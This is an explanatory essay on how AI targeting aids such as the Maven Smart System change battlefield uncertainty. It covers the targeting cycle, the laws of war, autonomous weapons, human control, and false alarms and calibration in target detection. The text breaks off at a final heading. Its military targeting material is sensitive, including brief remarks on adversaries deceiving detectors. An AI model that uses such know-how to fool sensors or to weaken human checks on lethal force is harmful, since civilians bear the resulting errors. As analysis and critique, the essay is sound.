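# How AI changes battlefield uncertainty and commanders' control over the use of force

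## Basic ideas about uncertainty in war and control over force

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, merge intelligence from many sensors, draft plans and guide weapons. AI appeals to them because commanders have always had to act on a partial and partly mistaken picture of the battlefield. Soldiers call this uncertainty about the enemy, their own forces and the situation the fog of war. AI removes some of the uncertainty but also adds some, because the software can be wrong in ways its users do not notice, and because an officer who approves an AI-generated proposal may have less say over the use of force than the approval suggests.

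### Fog and friction

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz estimated that three quarters of the things on which action in war depends are hidden in uncertainty, though nobody had measured the figure. He never used the exact phrase "fog of war", but he compared planning in war to working in twilight, where, as in fog or moonlight, things take on "exaggerated dimensions and an unnatural appearance". A commander may therefore lack a fact or be fairly confident of something false, and the false belief is often more dangerous.

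Clausewitz used the word "friction" for everything that makes easy things hard in war. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. He compared it to a traveller who expects the last leg of his journey to be easy, but finds no fresh horses, bad roads and a dark night. An army consists of individuals, any one of whom can cause a delay, and rain can turn a battalion's three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

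A general can know where the enemy is and still suffer friction, but friction also adds to the fog of war. When a battalion expected at noon doesn't arrive, the general no longer knows where it is. The US Marine Corps' *Warfighting* (1997) lists "complicated technologies" among the causes of self-inflicted friction.

### Four things a commander may not know

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a missile launcher that the enemy has hidden in a town. The commander is uncertain about the facts on the ground, including whether the vehicle under the netting is a launcher or a fuel lorry, and who lives next door. The commander is also uncertain about the enemy's intentions. The crew may mean to fire tonight, or they may have parked a decoy there to draw an attack.

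Commanders may also be unsure about the state of their own forces, such as whether the aircraft overhead has enough fuel or whether a friendly patrol has wandered into a particular street. People tend to forget this kind of uncertainty, but a commentator in War on the Rocks points out that when Clausewitz described three quarters of the factors in war as uncertain, he included those concerning one's own force as much as the enemy's.

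Last, commanders are uncertain about the effects of an attack, such as whether the bomb will destroy the launcher, how many civilians it will kill, and what the enemy will do next.

Commanders become less certain as they move from facts to forecasts. *The Nature of Command and Control*, the opening chapter of a 1996 Marine Corps manual, observes that a commander who is fairly sure of the enemy's location and strength will be less sure what to infer from them. Even if the inference is reasonable, the commander cannot know which of countless possible events will follow. *The Nature of Intelligence*, part of Marine Corps intelligence doctrine, follows the same order, with staff first establishing existing conditions and enemy capabilities, then using them to estimate what the enemy might do.

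The effects of a strike can stay uncertain long after the explosion. The first damage report mostly confirms that the weapon hit and gives an early estimate of the harm. Effects on behaviour may take weeks or months to show.

### What more data can settle

More information can resolve some of this uncertainty. A second sensor, a better camera angle or an intercepted radio call can show that the vehicle is a lorry. But some uncertainty remains however many sensors a force owns. The launcher crew may not have decided whether to fire, in which case there is no decision for a sensor to detect. The enemy also responds to what the commander does, which Clausewitz called the "living reaction" of war, so the strike itself changes the situation that the commander was trying to predict. Chance adds to the uncertainty, and so does the disproportion between cause and effect, since a minor incident can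 decide a battle.

Each of the four unknowns can have parts on both sides of this division. Engineers can estimate the blast of a given bomb quite well, but the enemy's reaction to it remains uncertain. An intercepted order may reveal what the enemy intends, but the enemy can then change its plans.

Even where data would help, collecting it takes time. The Marine Corps's *The Nature of Command and Control* describes three resulting problems: older information goes stale while staff gather the new, the enemy acts in the meantime, and the pace of operations limits how much anyone can absorb in time to act. It also says that too much information is as bad as too little, and probably as likely to occur. Clausewitz similarly observed that reports arrive piecemeal, and that a new one often gives a commander enough reason to doubt the plan but not enough information to replace it, so knowledge and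 uncertainty grow together.

Commanders know about some gaps in their knowledge and are unaware of others, and AI can produce either kind. If a system fails to identify a vehicle and reports "unknown", the commander can send a drone to look again. But if it labels a lorry as a launcher, the commander sees a launcher on the map and doesn't know there is anything to check.

### What it means to be in control

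The Marine Corps manual compares military control to a basketball team, whose members cooperate willingly under loose guidance. It calls the common picture of a chess player moving pieces a delusion, because nobody controls the weather or the enemy, and a senior commander does not really control the squads doing the fighting. The manual defines command as the exercise of authority and control as feedback, meaning the flow of information about what is happening, which lets the commander adjust. By this definition, a commander can lose control even when every subordinate obeys, if the reports coming back are missing or false.

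Control over the use of force is narrower than control over a battle, and easier to achieve. It covers whom one's own side uses force against, with what weapon and when, and whether someone can still stop it. Armed forces try to secure this control through procedures.

### The targeting cycle

The procedure is the targeting cycle, the steps from finding and identifying a target to approving, striking and assessing it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the cycle into six phases, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) uses nearly the same six. The two publications assign the work roughly as follows.

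1. The commander sets objectives, priorities and the criteria for identifying targets, and decides which approvals to delegate.
2. Intelligence analysts study the enemy's forces as a system and build a file on each possible target. Operations staff then lead validation, a check that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force).
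3. Targeting specialists work out which weapons would produce the desired effect, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander approves, rejects or amends the list of targets, and planners assign forces to them.
5. Units plan their missions, and operators such as pilots carry them out.
6. Intelligence and operations staff assess the results and may recommend another strike.

Military lawyers advise throughout the targeting process. They review targets and can ask for more intelligence, but under NATO doctrine the commander is responsible for targeting. NATO also wants formal records of decisions and advice, especially in the second and fourth phases.

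That is deliberate targeting, which is used for targets a force already knows about. A launcher that appears without warning calls for dynamic targeting, a faster sequence that the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A drone detects something (find). If staff decide it is not a target, they discard it or put it on the no-strike list; if they cannot tell, they keep looking. If it looks like a target, they point more sensors at it to confirm what it is, exactly where it is and how long it is likely to stay (fix). They keep watching it (track), and if they lose it, they usually have to fix it again and may have to find it again.

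The decision to attack comes in the "target" step, when staff validate the target, choose a weapon, estimate the civilian harm, clear the area of friendly forces and obtain approval. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this can be time-consuming. In the "engage" step, the crew receives the order and keeps checking for changes that might affect the decision. In the "assess" step, someone checks the result. Where one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, its crew may complete the first five steps with a much shorter approval process. The cycle could therefore already run very fast in some cases before AI was introduced.

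Uncertainty does the most harm when forces identify targets. NATO defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that something is a valid military objective, which involves establishing both its function and its location. If a target file has the right coordinates for a building but outdated information about its use, a precise weapon will still hit the building, even though it may no longer be a valid objective.

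### Three duties under the laws of war

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. Three of their duties matter most for targeting:

- Distinction: attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting) or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
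- Precautions: take constant care to spare civilians, and do everything feasible to check the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these rules, sets out all three as limits on any attack. The duty of constant care binds states by custom as well as by treaty, as Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) concluded from state practice in *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*. The ICRC (2020) treats the ban on disproportionate attacks as absolute, but commanders need take only feasible precautions.

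Each duty involves a different kind of uncertainty for the commander. Distinction depends on facts, while proportionality depends on a forecast, because the commander has to weigh harm and advantage before either occurs. NATO uses an American method to estimate civilian harm and insists that it should aid the commander's judgement, not replace it. Defenders of AI advice now claim the same role for their systems. The duty to take precautions in effect requires commanders to reduce uncertainty as far as practicable. NATO judges whether a precaution was feasible by the information reasonably available at the time, so better sensors and software arguably raise the standard of checking that a commander has to meet.

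Allies disagree about how sure a commander must be that a target is military. Under NATO doctrine, if there is doubt, a normally civilian object is presumed not to be contributing to military action. The United States entered a formal reservation, arguing that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status and that such a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows.

### Software that advises and weapons that choose

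The term "military AI" covers very different systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that an objection to one type often does not apply to another. The most important distinction here is between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people, who formally decide. The first such systems, in the 1970s, followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Wood and colleagues place these systems on the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, the American colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. The software sifts raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the situation (observe and orient), then generates and ranks options (decide).

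Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. In the launcher case, a decision-support system marks the vehicle and an officer orders the strike. With an autonomous weapon, somebody sends a munition over the district and the munition's software picks the vehicle.

On paper the difference is clear. It shrinks if the officer approves whatever the software marks.

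The Pentagon uses three categories for weapons. Academics more often describe a human as "in the loop" if the weapon needs that person's decision before it can attack, or "on the loop" if the person supervises and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the two sets of terms, but only roughly.

| Pentagon category | What the operator does | Loop term | Example |
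|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects a target or a specific group of targets, which the weapon then attacks | Human in the loop | Ukrainian drones that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches the weapon select and attack, and can intervene | Human on the loop | Altius drones, as their maker Anduril has marketed them |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon and need do nothing more | Neither | Israel's Harpy, which has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s |

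Whether a drone counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how a force uses it as well as on its hardware. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision before an Altius attacks, so the drone reportedly works as a semi-autonomous weapon even though it could run the whole mission by itself. Outsiders may also be unable to tell which mode a force used. Analysts still disagree about whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked retreating forces in Libya on its own, and the manufacturer disputes that it did.

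A "specific group of targets" is also hard to define. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, so the information the commander relied on is out of date. If the swarm searches the area and attacks whatever tanks it finds, it is hard to say that a person selected them, even though the commander chose the original formation.

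The categories also describe weapons, and it is unclear how they apply to software that only proposes courses of action. A person's formal place in the loop is therefore weak evidence of "meaningful human control", the disputed standard for how far people must govern decisions to use force. Opacity, the inability of users to see why a system gave a particular output, leaves an officer with little basis for overruling a recommendation. Brittleness, a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those of training and testing, means that a commander may authorise a system based on its error rate in tests and get a much higher one in the field. Speed reduces the time a person has to check a target and stop the attack.

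## How AI gives commanders a fuller picture, and what it cannot show

The American armed forces turned to AI because they were collecting far more imagery than their analysts could review. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones filmed around the clock and some of the footage went unwatched, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research centre. Precise figures for the backlog are not public, but the satellite company Maxar illustrated the scale in 2022, telling CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

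A missile launcher could therefore appear in unwatched video without any commander hearing of it. The data was also hard to combine. Drone footage, radar returns and intercepted signals came in incompatible formats, and analysts sometimes worked from printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that people spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it, though these figures are his recollection and don't come from a time study.

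Project Maven began in 2017 with software that searched drone footage. It has since produced the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support software for most steps of the targeting cycle. A Pentagon official counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). NATO's own version became fully operational in June 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026).

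### From camera to target list

In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected its version of Maven to 179 data sources, including drones, satellites, radar, intercepted communications and written reports. An expert interviewed by Al-Monitor (2026) called the system "essentially an overlay" on these sources. Connecting them removes doubt about whether someone else in the force already has the answer. It adds nothing that the sensors failed to collect, so a district that no drone has flown over stays blank.

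The next step is object detection. Engineers train computer-vision models on labelled images, and the models then scan video and satellite pictures and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a vehicle or another object of interest. A person confirms or rejects the label. This step reduces uncertainty about where things are more than about what they are, because a box means only that part of the image resembles the training pictures. That resemblance can depend on the weather. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts that soldiers testing Maven noticed one algorithm getting worse as conditions changed and asked the developers to improve it.

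A detection is one object at one place and moment. Three drones that film the same lorry for an hour may produce hundreds of detections, and a commander needs to know that they all show one lorry. Fusion software generally compares the detections' positions, times and appearance, and joins those that fit together into a track. A radio signal from the same spot can strengthen the identification. With a track, staff can tell whether a launcher is still in a town and which way it came. But if the launcher drives into a tunnel and a lorry drives out, the software may carry the launcher's label over to the lorry and mislead staff.

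Staff then compare the track with the force's records, including the positions of friendly units, information about civilians in the area and the results of earlier strikes. This makes commanders less uncertain about their own side, because a patrol that has wandered into the next street appears on the same map as the launcher. The comparison is less reliable when the records are out of date. According to a preliminary military assessment described in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), American intelligence maps failed to show that part of a former base at Minab, in Iran, had become a school.

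All of this appears on one live map, where users see only what their roles and clearances permit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the map replaced eight or nine separate systems; Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) gives the figure as "six, eight, ten". A shared map ends many arguments about whose picture is current. It may also remove a safeguard, because a mismatch between two screens used to give people a reason to check again.

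Finally, an analyst who believes the boxed vehicle is a launcher nominates it as a target. Maven lists the aircraft and artillery that could hit it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The pairing also accounts for each aircraft's weapons and the location of friendly troops, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. An officer approves the strike, orders it from the same screen and watches the result through the sensors. By this point the commander knows much more about which forces are available and will soon know whether the bomb hit, but is no more certain about how the launcher's owners will react.

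The system now also uses language models. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said that they can process thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends to do. Past movements are evidence of an adversary's habits, which can change. If the launcher has fired on each of the last four nights, an analyst can reasonably expect it to fire on the fifth, but the crew may have new orders.

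### Faster, with fewer people

The best-known measurement of Maven's benefits comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army formation that developed the system through its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff behind it. C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that the corps had also cut the time it takes to pass on a target to under a minute. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose findings appear in Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, reports that the time from detection to strike has fallen from hours to minutes.

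These savings are large, but the reports of them come mostly from people with a stake in the system. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The Iraq cell worked in a real war, while Scarlet Dragon units fired live rounds at practice targets. The comparison also covers only efficiency, so a cell could do well on it and still put too many lorries on its list.

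A force can use the time AI saves to think harder about each target or to handle more targets. The army's leaders have said they want to handle more, with units making a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Harper reports that Stanley credited Maven with helping the United States strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran.

Commanders can learn little from such totals about the effects they care about most. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes how the Pentagon used body counts to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the numbers to please their superiors, and even accurate numbers could not have measured the Viet Cong's determination to keep fighting. Only 2 per cent of American commanders later called the count an effective measure, according to a history that Gallitelli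 cites. Maven can count destroyed radars far more reliably than a platoon could count bodies in a jungle, but its users still have to work out whether losing the radars brings the enemy closer to giving up.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay have given the fullest explanation of why better software might leave commanders with harder decisions. They set it out in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) and developed it in *Prediction and Judgment* (2021). They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which correspond to the four stages of Boyd's loop.

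"Prediction" here has its statistical meaning of using available information to fill in missing information, so it covers labelling a vehicle in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will go. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that nearly every impressive achievement of AI up to 2020 was prediction in this sense. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Lindsay later illustrated the difference in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023): a machine can estimate the odds of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much one minds getting wet.

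The same holds for the launcher. Suppose the software correctly puts the chance that the vehicle is a launcher at 90 per cent, or odds of nine to one. If a commander simply weighed expected gains against expected losses, the strike would make sense only if bombing a lorry by mistake were less than nine times as bad as letting a launcher escape. The commander cannot learn from the video how the two harms compare, because that depends on who lives nearby, what the launcher might hit tonight and what the war is for. The laws of war also limit when the commander may strike.

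They then apply a basic idea from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and so they want more butter. Similarly, when prediction gets easier, armed forces make many more predictions, and good data and clear judgement become more valuable. Judgement matters more because somebody has to decide what to do about each additional box on the screen.

An exception is when people can settle the judgement in advance by specifying exactly which conditions call for which action. One decision at the top then covers thousands of cases, and machines can carry it out. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this to a diagnosis that always leads to the same treatment. With diabetes or depression, the right treatment varies, so a doctor has to assess each patient. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect war to resemble these illnesses more often, which would push difficult decisions down to junior officers.

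AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, but both tend to be lacking in war. Data are scarce and unreliable because the enemy hides and lies. Judgement is contested because allies, politicians and the services themselves disagree about aims and limits. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore sort military tasks by how good the data are and how clear the judgement is. Their example of automation going wrong is the false positive, where the system marks something as a lawful target when it is not.

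| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Events since then only partly fit the table. Stanley said in September 2026 that the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of AI, including targeting, but not good at joining up its supply data, so it was still working out how to sustain a long war. That is nearly the reverse of what the table suggests. This may be partly because records of spare parts are plentiful but scattered, and some are held by suppliers the government has yet to buy from. The Pentagon also put its effort into targeting first. A high rate of strikes is not evidence that the judgement behind them was sound,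 and judgement is the part of the argument that matters most for control over force.

Lindsay's 2023 article applies a stricter test, based on eight conditions under which machine learning works well, from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. War meets few of them, according to the article. Machine learning needs clear goals and prompt feedback, but war aims are disputed and shift. It suits tasks that nobody has to explain afterwards, and officers may have to justify a decision at a court martial. Tolerance of error is the condition war meets most easily, but that is not reassuring. Machine learning also needs the thing it has learned to stay fairly stable, so if AI speeds up fighting, its own training data will go out of date sooner.

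The campaign against Iran makes the article's joke that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be" look like a poor forecast of how fast armed forces would adopt AI. But Lindsay had also written that military AI works where an organisation faces a stable, well-defined problem, and parts of that campaign came close to one. Klare cites a White House list of targets that included 1,500 for air defence and 1,450 for Iran's industrial base. Factories do not move, so analysts can study them for years beforehand, which they cannot do with militiamen who live among civilians.

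Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that if a force becomes good at solving one problem, a clever opponent will change the problem. The launcher crew might learn what the detector misses, feed it false data, or park beside a clinic so that a correct identification leads to a much harder decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore doubt the common forecast that AI will make wars short, and think it could make them longer and less decisive.

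From late 2024, Klare reports, commanders could have Maven's language model draw up lists of targets and rank them by strategic importance. (The model was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove in 2026.) A critic could say that software has therefore begun to supply judgement as well, since ranking targets by importance looks like deciding what outcomes are worth. This fits within Goldfarb and Lindsay's framework, where the question is who made the value judgements behind a system's output, and when. Either somebody chose the ranking criteria or the model picked up an ordering from its training data, and in both cases the judgement came before the officer saw the list. An officer who takes the ranking as a fact about the enemy has therefore let someone else decide what matters.

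### Why surprise survives

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2025) that seeing the battlefield better should make it harder for an enemy to achieve surprise in the short term, but not to achieve the large surprises that start wars or change their course. He expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts and strategic planning, but the data that would reveal a strategic surprise are often missing. Secretive states are hard to spy on, law and secrecy rules keep existing information separated, and adversaries use their own AI to plant falsehoods.

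Brenner's main historical case in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A dispute in Washington over the risks kept American U-2 spy planes from flying over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts reasoned that because the Soviet Union had never placed offensive missiles abroad in such a way, it had not done so now. They were wrong, and Brenner thinks a system trained on historical data would tend to make the same error. Developers can add synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the statistical properties of real ones, but these records are also modeled on the past.

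Other surprises happened even though evidence was available. In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample signs that it meant to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a wargame about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Brenner's most recent example is President Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. If Brenner is right about that, the United States misjudged what Iran would do even though it had the most detailed targeting picture in its history in that war.

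These cases support Brenner less strongly than the Cuban one does. People ignored warnings, and a program that kept listing the evidence for an Egyptian attack might have changed somebody's mind. He would answer that a leader can disregard a program as easily as an analyst. Governments will also have many systems that disagree, so leaders can choose the forecast they prefer. If the systems all agree, he thinks surprise becomes more likely, presumably because nobody argues for the outcome they all missed.

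His deeper objection would apply even to a system with perfect data. A forecast does not change the weather, but a prediction that leads one government to move its troops may cause another to change its plan, an example of Clausewitz's "living reaction."

### The previous promise to lift the fog

Commanders have heard before that technology would give them a clear view. In the 1990s American defence leaders promoted "network-centric warfare", the idea that linking sensors, headquarters and weapons would give everyone the same information almost at once. The 2003 invasion of Iraq was its first big test, and early assessments were favourable. Ackerman (2003), in *Iraq War Operations Validate Hotly Debated Theories*, wrote that the quick victory had confirmed the theory. In Nextgov's *Network-centric warfare* (2003), one general gave the networks partial credit.

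The networks worked well for top commanders in Iraq, but many front-line soldiers might as well have been fighting in 1944, according to *Communication Breakdown in Iraq* (2004). MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004) describes the largest Iraqi counterattack of the war, which came on 3 April 2003 at a bridge over the Euphrates about 30 kilometres from Baghdad. Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone, whose battalion had to capture the bridge, considered it the most important piece of ground in the theatre after Baghdad, but nobody could tell him what was defending it.

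Bing West, a former assistant secretary of defence who wrote a book on the Marines' advance, thinks even perfect connections would not have changed the biggest decisions. They included whether to halt in the desert, whether to drive 110 kilometres to Baghdad, and whether to raid the city or seize it (West, 2004). In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, these decisions depended on judgement, and more data would have helped only a little.

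Hughes (2020), an American attack pilot, takes this episode as a warning in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*. Hughes repeats a commentator's remark that a "fog of systems" had replaced the fog of war, and argues that AI will make it worse. Armed forces tend to respond to labour-saving machines by asking more of each person. For example, as bombers became easier to operate, their crews shrank from nearly a dozen people to two. The 18th Airborne Corps's 20-person cell fits that pattern.

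Hughes also expects commanders to be unsure how their own machines will interpret events. In a wargame at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, one player pulled forces back to calm a crisis, and the AI systems tended to treat the withdrawal as an advantage to exploit. The players had to guess at the other side's intentions and at how both sides' software would behave. One wargame cannot show how often this would happen, and the software of 2020 is a weak guide to today's. But the game does show a kind of uncertainty that a commander in 1990 did not have. Hughes's remaining two reasons are machine-speed combat, which leaves people less time to think, and deception aimed at the software.

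Supporters of AI have a good reply to the comparison with Iraq, which is that the networks of 2003 worsened the overload by moving data around and leaving people to read it, while AI does much of the reading. Officials in 2003 wanted to identify a target, pass it on and launch a weapon within one or two minutes, and the corps can now pass a target on in less than one. Supporters can also make their case without promising a transparent battlefield. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, says only that AI helps leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react. Among scholars, Sticher, in *War and peace in the age of AI*, expects decision-makers to benefit in the end, despite the disinformation AI helps spread.

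This reply is convincing when the alternative is the old practice of leaving footage unwatched. Marcone would have been better off with a system that searched every available image of his bridge, provided that a drone had flown over it and the results reached his vehicle. The reply is less convincing when the label on the screen is wrong, because Marcone at least knew that he didn't know what was waiting for him and could prepare for the worst.

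## How often AI-assisted identification of targets is wrong

A detector can find nearly every missile launcher in a district, mistake only a small share of other vehicles for launchers, and still raise mostly false alarms. Targets are usually rare, so even a low error rate across thousands of harmless objects can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

### Rare targets and false alarms

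Suppose software examines 10,000 objects around a town, and 100 of them are launchers. The base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything a system examines, is 1 per cent. The software detects 90 per cent of the launchers, so it flags 90. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900 objects, which adds 198 lorries, buses and water tanks. Only 90 of the 288 flagged objects, or 31 per cent, are launchers.

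Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(launcher | flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the rule to mass surveillance and calls the problem the "base-rate trap". Trained professionals also overlook base rates. In an example from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a mammogram detects 80 per cent of breast cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. Only 1 per cent of the women have cancer, so only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it. Physicians often put that chance at 80 per cent.

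The launcher detector's maker could truthfully say that it wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless objects, while a critic could say that 69 per cent of its flags are wrong. It is also 97.9 per cent accurate overall, though software that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent. An "error rate" therefore means little until somebody says what it is a share of. (The 10 per cent that journalists reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected militants, was a share of the people marked.)

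Odds separate the effect of the detector from the effect of the place. Before the flag, the odds that an object is a launcher are 1 to 99. The detector flags 90 per cent of launchers and 2 per cent of other objects, so a flag multiplies the odds by 45, to 45 to 99. If the detector works equally well elsewhere, the multiplier stays the same, but the starting odds vary by district. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) does this calculation for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Where 17.3 per cent of defendants go on to commit violence, 47 per cent of its warnings are right. At a base rate of 2 per cent, 8 per cent of its warnings would be right.

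A commander can therefore improve accuracy by choosing where to look. In an interview, Katrina Manson says she has heard this argument from people who want to use weaker algorithms at sea (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). If civilian ships have had time to leave an area and half of what remains is hostile, 98 per cent of the flags from the detector in the example would be right. Accuracy falls as a campaign succeeds. Once the force has destroyed 80 of the 100 launchers, the software flags 18 of the remaining 20 and the same 198 harmless objects, so only 8 per cent of its flags are right. The software is the same as before, and a commander who trusted it in the first week might not notice that it has become less accurate.

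Slides that the US National Security Agency (NSA) produced in 2012, published as *SKYNET* (2015), describe a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan, based on the owners' calls and travel. Analysts had seven known couriers on which to train the algorithm, and tested it by withholding one at a time from the training data. When allowed to miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of other phones, which Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates would be about 99,000 phones. More training data cut the rate to 0.008 per cent, which would be about 4,400 phones.

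The analysts did not have to act on every flag, and looked at the top of a ranked list. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, which the analysts took as a good sign. But the highest-scoring person who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore worked for Al Jazeera. The slide also labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied, and a reporter who interviews militants may well travel the way a courier does. Critics thought some press accounts exaggerated the program, and Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes one rebuttal in The Guardian. The slides describe a search for leads and do not show that anyone died because of a score.

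### When a second sensor helps

Checking every object the camera flags with a second sensor can remove nearly all the false alarms. Suppose the second sensor is a radar with the same error rates as the camera, and its errors are independent of the camera's. It confirms 81 of the 90 flagged launchers but only about 4 of the 198 flagged harmless objects, so about 95 per cent of the confirmed objects are launchers. However, the force now misses 19 launchers instead of 10.

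The gain depends almost entirely on the two sensors' errors being independent. Some objects, such as a metal decoy shaped like a launcher, may mislead both sensors. The table shows how quickly the gain shrinks as these shared errors become more common.

| Second check | Launchers still flagged | Harmless objects still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 198 | 31% |
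| Radar with independent errors | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Radar shares a tenth of the camera's false alarms | 81 | 23 | 78% |
| Radar shares half of them | 81 | 101 | 45% |
| Second system repeats the first one's output | 90 | 198 | 31% |

Shared errors can also come from databases rather than sensors. If two systems look up a building in the same outdated database, as could have happened with the maps that omitted the school at Minab, their agreement adds no evidence. Similarly, Maven's 179 data sources provide fewer than 179 independent pieces of evidence if several of them repeat one intelligence report. Some targeting experts hope that an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps would catch these mistakes, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This could work because those services get their information elsewhere.

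A human reviewer is also a kind of second sensor. Analysts who study the video before seeing the software's label can make mistakes independently of it, but those who see the label first may adopt the software's mistakes, which moves the result towards the bottom row of the table.

### Thresholds and confidence scores

A detector usually gives each object a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the system flags it. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but raises more false alarms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a constructed example in which 30 per cent of the people in a group are true cases. A threshold of 0.50 misses 52.6 per cent of the true cases and wrongly flags 9.3 per cent of the others, while a threshold of 0.30 misses 26.6 per cent of the true cases and wrongly flags 26.9 per cent of the others. The right threshold depends on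 how bad each kind of mistake is, so a contractor who ships a default threshold has made part of the commander's judgement.

A system's confidence scores are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system is right. Nine in ten of the objects that a well-calibrated system scores at 90 per cent are what it labels them. An experimental US Air Force system was very poorly calibrated in 2021, and Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong". *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the system performed well under perfect conditions, but after a subtle change it was right about 25 per cent of the time while still rating its confidence at 90 per cent.

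Such a gap can reverse the commander's decision. Suppose the screen shows a 90 per cent chance that the target is a launcher. If that figure is right, a strike makes sense as long as bombing a lorry by mistake is less than nine times as bad as letting a launcher escape. If the true chance is 25 per cent, a strike makes sense only if the mistake is less than a third as bad as the escape.

Calibration can also fail because the base rate has changed, even if each picture is as clear as before. Suppose engineers calibrate a system on images, half of which show launchers. If they then use it in a town where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, a vehicle that scores 90 per cent has only about an 8 per cent chance of being one. They can correct for this if they know the local base rate, but in war the force is still trying to find that out. Bad weather and deception can lower accuracy further.

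Even a perfectly calibrated system can wrongly flag innocent people in one group more often than in another. In the constructed example, a second group has a base rate of 50 per cent. At the same threshold of 0.50, the system wrongly flags 26.7 per cent of that group's innocent members, nearly three times the rate in the first group. Civilians who live where fighters are common would face the higher rate.

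### Why armed forces rarely learn the true error rate

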